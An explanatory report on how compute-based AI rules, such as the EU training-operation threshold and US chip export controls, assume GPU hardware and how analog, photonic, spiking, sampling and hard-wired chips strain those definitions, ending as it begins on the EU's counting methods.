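# GPU-Era Assumptions in the Rules That Govern AI Computing Power

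## What the rules measure and the machine they picture

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the computing power that developers need to build and run it. It is appealing because computing power comes in countable units from a few suppliers, and legislators can attach a duty to a number more easily than to a word like "dangerous". The European Union places extra duties on developers whose models took more than a set number of arithmetic operations to train. The United States restricts exports of chips above a set performance score. Other rules depend on memory bandwidth, the speed of a data-centre network or the number of transistors on a chip.

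Officials wrote most of these numbers with one kind of machine in mind: thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs) in a data centre, each with its own fast memory, all joined by a fast network. The GPU began as a chip for drawing images and is now the most common accelerator, a chip that does the arithmetic of AI models quickly. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) makes the broader claim that current frameworks suit only centrally trained networks on von Neumann hardware, the standard design in which memory and processor are separate. That claim is more accurate for some parameters than for others, and judging it takes some knowledge of what the machine does.

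### How a GPU trains a model

A neural network, the kind of program behind today's large AI models, stores what it has learned as many numbers called weights, arranged in tables called matrices. To process a sentence, the computer turns the words into matrices too and multiplies them by each layer's weights in turn, which is called the forward pass. In training, the model predicts the next token (a fragment of text). The software compares the prediction with the real text, then runs a backward pass to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass because each layer needs two matrix multiplications instead of one, the first to correct its weights and the second to carry the error back to the previous layer.

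So nearly all the arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and a small case shows how to count it:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2&3\\4&5&6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}7&8\\9&10\\11&12\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}58&64\\139&154\end{pmatrix}$$

The 58 in the top left corner is a running total that starts at zero. Adding 1 × 7 gives 7, adding 2 × 9 gives 25, and adding 3 × 11 gives 58. Each step is one multiply-accumulate, or MAC, which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to the running total. Each of the four entries takes three MACs, so the whole product takes 12.

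By convention a MAC counts as two operations, which makes 24. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, used this convention in a proposed reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024), which counts one computation of the form D = A × B + C as two operations. A stricter count gives 20, because the first addition for each entry only adds to zero. The difference hardly matters when the matrices are large. Multiplying an *m* × *k* matrix by a *k* × *n* matrix takes *mkn* MACs, which the convention counts as 2*mkn* operations, and one part in 2*k* of that total is overcounting. That is a sixth in the example above and about 0.01 percent when *k* is 4,096.

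The same reasoning gives a quick estimate for a whole training run. Each weight takes part in roughly one MAC per token on the forward pass (two operations) and two on the backward pass (four more). A model with 100 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion tokens, therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations. This count is dense, meaning it includes every matrix entry, even zeros. Sparse arithmetic skips the zeros, and how to count its operations is disputed.

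### Bit length, peak rate and achieved rate

The law uses two quantities with nearly the same abbreviation. FLOP is a count of floating-point operations, and FLOP/s is a rate, the number per second, which must be multiplied by time to give a total. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) follows the usual practice of applying the count to training runs and the rate to hardware. People do confuse the two. Kashif and colleagues, for example, expand "FLOPs" as operations per second in a paper that also discusses the EU's training threshold, which is a total.

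A floating-point number works like scientific notation, with a whole number of fixed length scaled by an exponent. Its bit length is the number of binary digits it occupies. Shorter numbers need smaller multiplying circuits and less memory traffic, so a chip can process more of them each second. On a typical recent GPU, halving the length from 16 bits to 8 about doubles the rate, so a quoted speed is incomplete without the bit length.

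The speed on a data sheet is a peak, equal to the number of multiply-accumulates (MACs) the chip can complete per clock tick, times the ticks per second, times two, because each MAC counts as two operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that uses Nvidia's H100 GPU as its unit of computing power, gives the chip's speed as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or about 495 trillion MACs per second. The US export score, total processing performance (TPP), is the speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length, so the H100 scores 989 × 16 = 15,824.

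No training run reaches the peak for long, mainly because the arithmetic units have to wait for numbers from memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked vertically and placed next to the processor, delivers about 3.35 terabytes per second on the H100. To stay busy at 989 trillion operations per second, the chip must perform roughly 295 operations for every byte it fetches. Matrix multiplication can reach this ratio because it uses each number many times. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes 2*n*³ operations, but only 3*n*² numbers (two matrices in, one out) have to move between memory and processor. At two bytes per number, that is *n*/3 operations per byte. Even in this ideal case, matrices smaller than about 900 on a side leave the arithmetic units idle part of the time.

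Moving data between chips also takes time. A model with a trillion weights at 16 bits fills two terabytes, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone would occupy 25 chips. Training needs several times more memory to hold the corrections and intermediate results, so engineers split the work. Some chips hold different layers, some hold slices of the same matrix, and whole groups of chips work on different batches of text and then average their corrections. The chips exchange all of this data over the interconnect, and any chip that finishes early waits for the others.

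The gap between peak and achieved rates matters to a regulator. Suppose a developer uses 10,000 H100s to perform 10²⁶ operations. This takes 117 days at peak and 293 days at 40 percent of peak, a plausible figure for a large run. An inspector who knows the number of chips and the number of days can calculate the maximum number of operations, but can't calculate the actual number without knowing the average rate the chips achieved.

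A chip's peak rate depends partly on how the chip is manufactured. A process node, such as 16/14 nanometres, is the label for a generation of chip manufacturing. The label no longer corresponds to any single dimension on the chip, but newer nodes fit more transistors into each square millimetre and use less energy per operation, which makes room for more MAC circuits. At about the 16/14 nanometre generation, makers of advanced logic chips also moved from planar (flat) transistors to non-planar ones, whose channel is raised or surrounded. US officials use advanced nodes and non-planar transistors as signs that a factory can make powerful accelerators.

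### The instruments and their legal status

The table gives the position in December 2026. Several entries have changed within the past two years, three of them in November 2026.

| Instrument | Quantity it measures | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Total training operations; peak rate and network speed of a computing cluster | Revoked January 2025 |
| BIS reporting proposal (September 2024) | The same quantities, with changed network and sparsity terms | Proposed; no final rule |
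| EU AI Act, systemic-risk presumption | Total training operations | In force |
| US state laws (California, New York) | Total training operations | California: in effect since January 2026. New York: signed December 2025, takes effect January 2027 |
| US chip controls | TPP, and TPP per unit of chip area | In force |
| US data-centre control | Combined TPP that a data centre provides to certain customers | In force since 19 November 2026, as an interim rule |
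| US memory controls | Bandwidth of a memory stack relative to its area | In force |
| US foundry controls | Process node, transistor type and transistor count | In force; tightened November 2026 |
| US AI Diffusion rule (January 2025) | TPP of exported chips; training operations behind closed model weights | Unenforced from May 2025; mostly rescinded 19 November 2026 |

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) was the first US measure to make companies report on training compute. BIS ran one mandatory survey under it, in January 2024, and that September proposed quarterly reports, which it expected to affect between zero and 15 companies. President Trump revoked the order on returning to office. A further Trump order, published in January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), directed officials to review everything done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind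 whatever conflicted with the new policy. BIS has issued no final rule. The proposal also rested on the Defense Production Act, which is still in force, so it has some legal basis. But BIS wrote it to carry out the revoked order, and it is probably best described as dormant. It is still useful as evidence because few US documents explain so plainly how to count an operation.

The threshold is in force in Europe. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists the EU presumption as in force and the US order as revoked.

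The export controls have a more complicated history. In November 2023 BIS began to require a licence for sending advanced chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the company's facilities are. The AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 added a worldwide licensing system, with revised chip controls and a new control on the weights of certain closed models. It also moved part of the 2023 requirement to a different section of the regulations (Crowell & Moring, 2026). When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the new rule, exporters could not tell whether the 2023 requirement still applied. BIS said in guidance of 31 May 2026 that it did, and Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* (2026) describes the requirement as fully in force throughout.

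Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS also formally removed most of the Diffusion rule on 19 November, including the entry for model weights. BIS kept one licence exception, for chip manufacturing, and the worldwide reach of its rule on foreign-made chips. Earlier accounts, which call the Diffusion rule unenforced, are out of date.

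The November rule also put TPP to a new use, controlling remote access to computing power. Since 2009 BIS had held that renting out computing power over a network was not an export, so the chip controls applied only to the physical chips. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes that history and the new requirement. Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 of aggregate TPP to a company based in one of the restricted countries. That threshold equals about 760 H100s. BIS (2026) presented the rule as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipment. The new control does not cover high-bandwidth memory, which keeps its own entry on the control list. BIS also narrowed the ways a manufacturer can rebut the foundry controls' presumption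 that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is restricted. Comments on the rule close on 19 January 2027, and the threshold could still change.

A rule's parameters and its consequences can also change separately. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a final rule from January, moved some licence applications for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The change covered Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and weaker chips already on sale in the United States. The H200's performance had not changed and it still needed a licence, but approval became more likely.

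### Three tests for a parameter

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies three assumptions behind a training-compute threshold: that someone can reliably measure or report the compute, that the threshold separates riskier systems from safer ones, and that it will continue to do so. The paper treats all three as doubtful, the last because training compute for leading systems has doubled about every six months while the legal threshold stays fixed. These doubts apply even if every developer always uses GPUs. Other hardware raises a more basic question, which is whether training compute exists there as a quantity to measure.

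That suggests three tests. The first, definition, is whether the legal wording refers to a quantity that exists on the machine in question. "Operations per clock tick", for example, is undefined on a machine without a clock. The second, measurement, is whether a developer or inspector could determine the number from records that someone might realistically keep. The third, tracking, is whether a higher number still goes with more capable AI, roughly as it does on GPUs.

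An easy case needs no unusual hardware. Take the total of training operations, on ordinary GPUs, and change only the method: the developer trains a smaller model and lets it do more work when answering. It might write out long chains of reasoning, or produce many attempts and pick the best. The parameter passes on definition, because training still consists of countable multiplications and additions. It passes on measurement too, since the developer can multiply out weights and tokens as above, or work from chip-hours and the achieved rate. (Regulators are in a weaker position. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no jurisdiction with an independent technical way to check what developers report.)

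The training-compute threshold fails to track capability because it doesn't count the computation a model does while answering, however much that adds to what the system can do. Ansari suggests that a capability requiring 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might require only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length or samples repeatedly. The factor of 100 is an illustration, not an experimental result, so the size of the gap is uncertain, though its direction isn't in much doubt. Ansari still keeps the threshold as a first screen for models that deserve a closer look.

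The repair depends on which test a parameter fails. Better drafting can fix a failure of definition. For example, Kashif and colleagues point out that engineers count spikes per second on brain-inspired chips, so legislators could name the event they want counted. A failure of measurement calls for different records or instruments. Neither remedy helps with a failure of tracking, because a regulator could count every training operation perfectly and still miss a system that does its extra work after training ends.

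## Hardware that computes in other ways

What a machine physically does determines whether a legal quantity such as "training operations" exists on it. Most alternatives to the GPU are one of five kinds of device. Analog in-memory chips multiply using electric currents, and photonic processors multiply using light. Spiking chips pass brief pulses between artificial neurons. Sampling chips generate random bits with adjustable odds, and hard-wired chips have one model's weights built into their circuits.

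| Device | Unit of work | What sets the precision | Training on the device | What stays digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analog in-memory chip | One list of numbers passed through a grid of resistors | Accuracy of the resistors, noise, converters | Possible in principle, awkward in practice | Control, storage of results, most steps between layers |
| Photonic processor | One list of numbers passed through an optical circuit | Light sources, detectors, converters | Very small networks, or one step of a larger job | The same, plus all memory |
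| Spiking chip | One pulse delivered over one connection | Number and timing of pulses, bits per weight | Local learning rules on some chips | On many designs, the whole chip |
| Sampling chip | One random draw of one bit | Number of draws averaged | No language model so far | Everything except the sampling |
| Hard-wired chip | An ordinary multiply-accumulate with one factor fixed | Bits per weight, chosen before manufacture | No | The whole chip |

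### Analog in-memory chips

A GPU spends much of its time and energy moving weights from memory to the arithmetic units. An analog in-memory chip computes where the weights are stored. Each weight is the conductance (how easily current flows) of a tiny device where two wires cross. The inputs are applied as voltages on the rows. By Ohm's law, the current through each device equals voltage times conductance, so it represents the input multiplied by the weight. The currents in each column add up on a shared wire, giving the sum of these products.

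The earlier matrix example calculated 1 × 7 + 2 × 9 + 3 × 11 = 58. To do the same calculation with currents, an engineer sets three devices in a column to 7, 9 and 11 microsiemens and applies 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 volts. The resulting currents of 0.7, 1.8 and 3.3 microamps add up to 5.8 microamps, which an analog-to-digital converter turns into a number. A grid of 256 rows and 256 columns performs 65,536 multiply-accumulates this way at once.

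Nothing inside the grid has a bit length. If the third device drifts from 11 to 10.45 microsiemens, the column delivers 5.635 microamps. A 4-bit converter covering 0 to 15 microamps in steps of 1 outputs 6 before and after the drift, while a finer converter would pick up the error along with the signal. The useful precision therefore depends on how exactly the chip can set each conductance, how much noise there is, how many rows are active and how good the converters are at both ends.

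Engineers can get more precision by splitting numbers up, which they call bit slicing. The 8-bit weight 183 equals 11 × 16 + 7, so one grid can hold the 11 and another the 7. A digital circuit then multiplies the first grid's result by 16 and adds the second's. The chip does two analog multiplications where a GPU would do one at 8 bits.

The same grid can also run backwards, in a sense. With amplifiers that feed the outputs back to the inputs, the circuit settles into the voltages *x* that satisfy *Ax* = *b*, where *A* is the matrix stored in the grid. A standard digital method needs about 2*n*³/3 operations to solve *n* such equations, or 1.4 million when *n* is 128. The analog circuit settles once. Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026), in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, a review whose section on in-memory computing has a Peking University researcher, Zhong Sun, as its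 first author, describe how to make such a solver accurate even when its parts are not. The method is to solve, measure the remaining error, and solve again for the error. If the equation is 4*x* = 10 and the circuit's answers come out 4 percent low, the first answer is 2.4. That leaves 0.4 unexplained, the circuit offers 0.096 as the correction, and the total becomes 2.496. A third pass gives 2.49984. So the precision of the answer depends partly on how many passes the user runs, and a data sheet can't settle it. (Some matrices magnify small errors, and for those the method needs extra preparation.)

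For each token, a language model stores a "key" and a "value", two lists of numbers used in processing later tokens. Resistive devices are poorly suited to this growing store because they wear out with repeated rewriting. *Analog In-Memory Computing Attention Mechanism for Fast and Energy-Efficient Large Language Models* (2024) instead uses gain cells, which hold a number as charge on a small capacitor. One array compares the current token with the stored keys and sends its results as pulses directly to a second array, which combines the values. A digital counter measures pulse widths only at the second array's output. The charge leaks with a time constant of 5 milliseconds, so about 37 percent remains after that time. Gain cells may therefore be acceptable for holding recent context, but they are useless for storing weights.

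Ulmann and colleagues identify several obstacles to building bigger systems. Conductances vary between devices and drift over time. Rewriting them for each layer of a large model takes energy and shortens the chip's life. They also describe an "ADC wall", where analog-to-digital conversion in a network with many layers can use more energy and chip area than the analog arithmetic. A headline efficiency figure that covers the grid but not the converters is therefore close to meaningless. Because no two chips hold quite the same weights, engineers must train, or at least fine-tune, a network on the chip that will run it. The result does not transfer to other chips, which is why some researchers call this "mortal computation".

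### Photonic processors

A photonic processor encodes its inputs in beams of light. A common building block, the Mach–Zehnder interferometer, splits a beam in two, delays one half and recombines the halves. The delay controls how much they reinforce or cancel each other. With a delay of a third of a wavelength, a quarter of the light leaves by a given exit, so an input of brightness 0.8 comes out at 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. A mesh of these devices applies a matrix of weights in the time light takes to cross it. Detectors then turn the light into currents, which converters turn into numbers.

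Conversion takes energy, while the arithmetic itself takes almost none. An *n* × *n* mesh performs *n*² multiply-accumulates and needs 2*n* conversions, *n* on the way in and *n* on the way out. That is *n*/2 multiply-accumulates per conversion, or 8 for a 16 × 16 mesh and 64 for a 128 × 128 mesh. This ratio explains much of the field's record. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites a modelling study of transformers, the standard design for language models, on optical hardware. The study found energy savings mainly with large models and large batches, where the energy saved on multiplication outweighs the fixed amount used for conversion.

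*Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (2025) describes two accelerators from 2025 that mark the current scale. S. R. Ahmed and colleagues combined four 128 × 128 photonic cores with 12-nanometre digital control chips and ran ResNet (an image classifier), BERT (a language model from 2018) and a program that learned to play Atari games. The processor reached 65.5 trillion operations per second on 78 watts of electronic power. If each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, that is 500 million passes per second through each core. S. Hua and colleagues built a 64 × 64 accelerator with more than 16,000 optical components, which runs at up to 1 GHz with a delay as short as 3 nanoseconds.

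The delay is impressive, but the energy figure is less so. The photonic chip performs 65.5 trillion operations per second on 78 watts, or 0.84 trillion per joule, while an H100 rated at 700 watts manages about 1.4 trillion per joule at its 16-bit peak. The comparison is rough, because the two chips represent numbers differently and the figures don't come from running the same model on both, but it doesn't suggest that photonic arithmetic has overtaken the GPU.

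Smaller prototypes can run large models by tiling, which means splitting each matrix into pieces that fit the hardware. *A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate* (2026) reports a 16 × 16 core that ran the matrix operations of BERT-mini, a four-layer model used here to sort news stories into categories. Software cut each matrix into 16 × 16 pieces, 256 of them for a 256 × 256 matrix, and fed them through the core one at a time. The outputs closely matched those of the electronic version, including a tendency to confuse business stories with science and technology ones. This is good evidence of accuracy on an easy task, but processing 256 pieces in sequence loses much of the speed that made computing with light attractive.

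Some products called photonic do no arithmetic with light. Lightmatter's Passage, which the survey lists as an early product, uses light to carry data between chips, so ordinary digital circuits still do the arithmetic.

### Spiking chips

Spiking chips, also called neuromorphic chips, imitate the way nerve cells signal. Each artificial neuron keeps a running total. When a pulse (a spike) arrives over a connection, the neuron adds that connection's weight to the total. When the total passes a threshold, the neuron sends out a spike and resets. For example, if the threshold is 1.0 and three connections have weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, spikes on the first two bring the total to 0.9, and a spike on the third brings it to 1.2, so the neuron fires.

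That took three additions and no multiplications, and connections that carried no spikes required almost no work. A neuron with 1,000 connections, 50 of them active, handles 50 events where a dense calculation would perform 1,000 multiply-accumulates. The amount of work therefore depends on the input, so the same chip running the same network does more for a busy scene than for a still one. Precision depends on time as well as on the weights. A neuron that can fire once in each of 15 time steps can express 16 levels, equivalent to 4 bits, and 8 bits would take 255 steps. Schemes that use the exact timing of each spike need fewer steps.

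Some of these chips can learn while they run. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a connection grows stronger when its spike arrives just before the neuron fires, and weaker when it arrives just after. Each connection needs only local information, so no error signal has to travel back through the network, and the weights can keep changing after the chip is in use, with no clear end to training.

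Results are hard to compare because research groups have reported different quantities. Kashif and colleagues mention synaptic operations per second, joules per inference and spikes per neuron, and describe NeuroBench, an academic and industrial project to make results comparable. Their main example of a capable system is IBM's NorthPole. Sixteen NorthPole cards in one server ran a language model with 3 billion weights, derived from IBM's Granite family, using 4-bit weights and 4-bit intermediate values. The GPUs in the comparison, including the A100 and H100, used 16-bit intermediate values. NorthPole responded faster and used less energy, but part of that advantage presumably came from its lower numerical precision.

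Memory explains much of the rest. Each card has 192 megabytes of on-chip memory that delivers 13 terabytes per second, about four times the bandwidth of an H100's stacked memory. Sixteen cards hold about 3 gigabytes, which is enough for 3 billion weights, since these take up only 1.5 gigabytes at 4 bits each.

Kashif and colleagues use NorthPole to argue that operation counts miss what neuromorphic hardware can do. NorthPole is an odd example because, although its design is inspired by the brain, here it ran an ordinary transformer, whose matrix multiplications can be counted. Those operations did use integers instead of floating-point numbers. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* classifies NorthPole under near-memory inference. The argument is stronger for chips that compute with spikes, but those chips have achieved much less on language tasks.

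### Sampling chips

A sampling chip, which its makers often call thermodynamic, uses the electrical noise that other chips suppress. Its basic part is the probabilistic bit, or pbit, a circuit that flips at random between +1 and −1. Neighbouring pbits influence the odds of each flip. Users set the strengths of the connections between pbits, which define a probability distribution, and the chip returns random samples from it rather than a single answer.

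Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026) introduced the Z1, with about 269,000 pbits on a chip that should draw under one watt. Each pbit connects to 16 others and can redraw its value 50 million times per second. If its neighbours have the values *h*ⱼ, the connections have strengths *J*ⱼ and the pbit has a built-in bias *b*, its average value is

$$\mathbb{E}[v]=\tanh\Big(b+\sum_{j=1}^{16}J_j h_j\Big)$$

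The sum in brackets is a row of a matrix multiplication, and tanh is a smooth function that maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. A neural network layer combines these two steps in much the same way. If the sum is 0.5, the pbit's average value is 0.46, and it reads +1 about 73 percent of the time. To recover the 0.46, the system must draw many samples and average them.

Higher precision takes more time because the error of an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples. Each extra bit therefore takes four times as many samples, and going from 4 bits to 8 takes 256 times as many. The user can choose a different precision for every run, including a fractional number of bits.

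Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) describes a small transformer-like language model designed around the Z1 chip. The model represents each number with four pbits, so a pbit with 16 connections can take in only four numbers, and every matrix that runs on Z1 has only four non-zero entries per row. An FPGA, a reprogrammable digital chip on the same board, does the steps that Z1 cannot. Extropic estimates that a four-layer version uses 294.5 nanojoules per token, including 8.7 for sampling. It estimates that an H100 running a dense equivalent with 11.55 million weights would use 40.9 microjoules per token at 10 percent of the GPU's peak rate, or 139 times as much, and 4.09 microjoules at full rate, or 14 times as much.

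These energy figures are projections, which Extropic based on experiments with similar pbits in an earlier chip. It has sent the Z1 design for manufacture and plans early access in 2027. The estimate leaves out the energy of moving data between Z1 and the FPGA, and the number of Z1 chips the model would need.

It also leaves out the model's last step, a dense multiplication that gives every token in the vocabulary a score. This omission affects the comparison more than anything else. Extropic estimates that the Z1 system would use about 136 microjoules per token in total with the last step on the FPGA. On a GPU, the step takes about 51 million operations, because the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens and the model is 512 numbers wide. At the 0.177 picojoules per operation that Extropic assumes for an H100, that adds 9 microjoules and brings the H100's total to about 13 microjoules at full rate,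 or 132 at 10 percent of that rate. The Z1 system would therefore use about as much energy as a badly utilised GPU and ten times as much as a well utilised one. If a GPU did the last step for both, the Z1 system would save a little under a third. The last step takes a smaller share in larger models, so the saving could grow, but nobody has yet built a larger one.

Because it is sparse, the model also needs more training operations. Extropic extrapolates that it needs about ten times as many as GPT-2, a dense model from 2019, to predict text equally well.

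Other companies design sampling hardware for different problems. Normal Computing designed its CN101 chip to solve linear systems and to sample by a kind of random walk, and it plans later chips for image and video generation. *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026), from the UK's research funding agency ARIA, presents CN101 as part of a search for more efficient computers based on principles found in nature. Neither source gives a result for a language model.

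### Chips with the model built in

The fifth kind of device is entirely digital. Its designers build a finished model's weights into the chip, so the chip doesn't have to fetch them from memory. Fixing a weight also simplifies the circuit around it. A 3-bit weight has only eight possible values, so the chip could calculate eight multiples of an input once, with each output wired to the multiple that matches its weight. The unit of work is still a multiply-accumulate, and anyone who knows the model can count these operations.

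The Canadian company Taalas has built a chip, the HC1, that runs only Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 Meta model with 8 billion weights. Taalas lists 53 billion transistors on 815 square millimetres, made with TSMC's 6-nanometre process. That is fewer than seven transistors per weight, counting every transistor on the chip. Bajic's launch post for the company, *The path to ubiquitous AI*, gives a speed of 17,000 tokens per second for a single user. In *AI inference cast in silicon*, heise online reports almost 16,000 when it tried the public demonstration.

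This is the strongest result among the five kinds of device because the speed is for a complete language model producing text, including any conversion and memory traffic. For the same model, heise online gives about 230 tokens per second for Nvidia's H200 and 1,936 for Cerebras, a maker of wafer-sized chips. The claims that the device is 20 times cheaper to build and uses a tenth of the power come only from the device's maker.

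Tokens per second for one user is the measure that most favors a hard-wired chip over a GPU. At 16 bits, Llama 3.1 8B fills 16 gigabytes, and a GPU serving one user must read all of it for every token. An H100's memory can deliver that much about 209 times per second, so its arithmetic units are idle nearly all the time. Operators avoid this by serving many users at once, because each reading of the weights then serves all of them. The HC1 also uses a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit weights, which Bajic concedes lowers quality somewhat compared with GPU versions.

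A finished HC1 chip cannot be retrained, but it accepts low-rank adapters, small additional matrices whose output the chip adds to that of its fixed weights. Developers train these adapters on other hardware, then load them onto the chip. To change the base model, Taalas makes a new chip. CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026) reports that only two of more than 100 manufacturing layers differ between models and that the process takes about two months.

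It is still unclear how well this approach will work for the largest models. CBINEWS puts the capacity of the next chip, HC2, at about 20 billion weights, so a leading model would need many chips. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* gives a simulated speed of 12,000 tokens per second for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025), which also describes a design rather than a working chip, estimates the cost for a 120-billion-weight model. A straightforward design would need at least $6 billion of photomasks, the stencils that print a chip's layers. Moving the weights into the metal wiring lets all the chips share 60 of 70 masks and cuts the cost by a factor of 112, to roughly $54 million.

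AMD evidently thinks the approach has a future. In August it announced that it would buy Taalas and combine the technology with its own GPUs (AMD, 2026). It completed the purchase on 17 November for about $2.9 billion, according to *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026).

### Which devices have trained a language model

None of the five has trained a large language model by itself. Developers trained the models described so far on conventional digital hardware, then moved them to the unusual chip. These include Z1T, which Extropic trained before it had a Z1 to run it on, and many spiking networks, which researchers often make by training an ordinary network and converting it. SpikingBrain, a pair of language models from the Chinese Academy of Sciences in 2025, uses signalling modelled on the brain's, but its developers trained it on a cluster of GPUs. A rule based on training operations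 applies to such models as it does to any others.

Training a model on an analog chip is harder than running one because the backward pass needs exact values from the forward pass, and small mismatches between devices distort the corrections it computes. Engineers can calculate those values digitally, but they then need converters between every pair of layers, which adds the overhead they were trying to avoid.

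One solution is to change how the network learns. In equilibrium propagation, which Ulmann and colleagues describe, the circuit settles twice, first with its outputs free and then with a weak force nudging them towards the right answer. Each weight then changes according to the difference between the squared voltages across its device in the two states. No error signal travels back through the network, and the chip's imperfections do little harm because they are present in both states. A photonic core can do something closer to the standard method. The lithium niobate prototype did train on the chip, but its task was XOR, deciding whether two binary digits differ, which has four possible inputs.

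In *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures*, Wang, Müller and colleagues (2024) came much closer to a language model. They used direct feedback alignment, which multiplies the output error by a fixed random matrix and sends the result to every layer at once. The network gradually adapts until this scrambled feedback becomes useful. Random matrices are easy to produce in optics, because a material that scatters light multiplies it by one. The team shone a laser off an array of tiny mirrors that encoded the error as −1, 0 or 1, through such a material and onto a camera. At full size the device takes a million inputs, gives two million outputs and runs 340 times per second, which the team rates at up to 1,500 trillion operations per second on less than 30 watts. That is more than an H100's 16-bit peak, although no one can choose the matrix and each input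 has only three possible values.

With this device they trained a transformer with 1.07 billion weights, about the size of GPT-2, on film dialogue. The optics supplied the training signal directly to 330 million of the weights, and conventional backpropagation on digital hardware trained the rest. The model learned to write in script form, with names at the start of lines and increasingly sensible phrases, but successive lines had little logical connection. Its context was limited to 24 tokens, which the team chose to keep the number of optical steps manageable. Training took about 20 hours, compared with about 2 for backpropagation alone in the same configuration.

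The device was slow partly because the language task used matrices of only about 1,000 by 1,000, when it could have handled a million by two million. On a climate-prediction task with much larger inputs, an optically trained transformer came close to the conventional one in accuracy. The optical method caught up in speed only in timing tests on very large, simple networks, where it took 13.09 milliseconds per sample against 13.39 for the conventional method. Wang and colleagues see this as a sign that the optical method would have an advantage at greater size. They may be right, but a 2 percent lead at the largest size tested is weak evidence.

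The language run was tiny by current standards. The model was trained on about 1.2 million tokens of text, passing through them twice. At six operations per weight per token, conventional training would have taken about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ operations, some 400 million times fewer than the 100-billion-weight example in the previous section. In the optical run, scattered light did some of the multiplications in place of digital circuits.

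## Training thresholds and what counts as an operation

The run in Wang and colleagues' experiment was far below any legal threshold, so nobody had to decide whether its scattered light performed "operations" in the legal sense. For a larger run, the answer would depend on the wording of the legal definition, which varies between laws.

| Rule | Training threshold | Unit | Status in December 2026 |
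|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10²⁵ | Floating-point operations | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Integer or floating-point operations | Revoked |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Integer or floating-point operations | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ | Integer or floating-point operations | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
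| South Korea, decree under the AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ | Floating-point operations | In force since January 2026, with a grace period for fines |
| US Senate bill S. 2938 (Hawley and Blumenthal) | 10²⁶ | Integer or floating-point operations | Proposed; lapses in January 2027 unless passed |

The American wording covers integers (whole numbers with no exponent) as well as floating-point numbers. California legislators had already used it in SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill also required a training cost above $100 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

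New York's RAISE Act was broader at first. The December 2025 version counted "computational operations", added a cost test, and covered smaller models that a developer had spent at least $5 million distilling from a frontier model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Hochul signed a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026 (Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026), which uses California's definition of a covered model (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). "Computational operations" was the better phrase for unusual hardware because it did not specify a number format. BIS had also used the phrase in its 2024 reporting proposal, with integer and floating-point operations as examples.

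The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also amended the AI Act, postponing many duties for high-risk systems, but it did not change Article 51 or the definition of a floating-point operation. The Commission can still change the compute threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year.

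The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". An assignment stores a value, so a literal count of a multiply-accumulate, D = A × B + C, would be three operations (a multiplication, an addition and the assignment to D) instead of the usual two. A model trained with 7 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual count would then be at 1.05 × 10²⁵, over the threshold. Nobody counts this way, including the Commission, which weakens the case for reading the definition literally when doing so would exclude operations.

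### The Commission's two methods

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain the most detailed official instructions for counting training operations. They don't bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. Developers may use any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30 percent of the figure they report, and the guidelines describe two such methods.

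The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips *N*, the time in seconds *L*, the peak rate of each chip *H* and the average utilisation *U*:

$$C = N \cdot L \cdot H \cdot U$$

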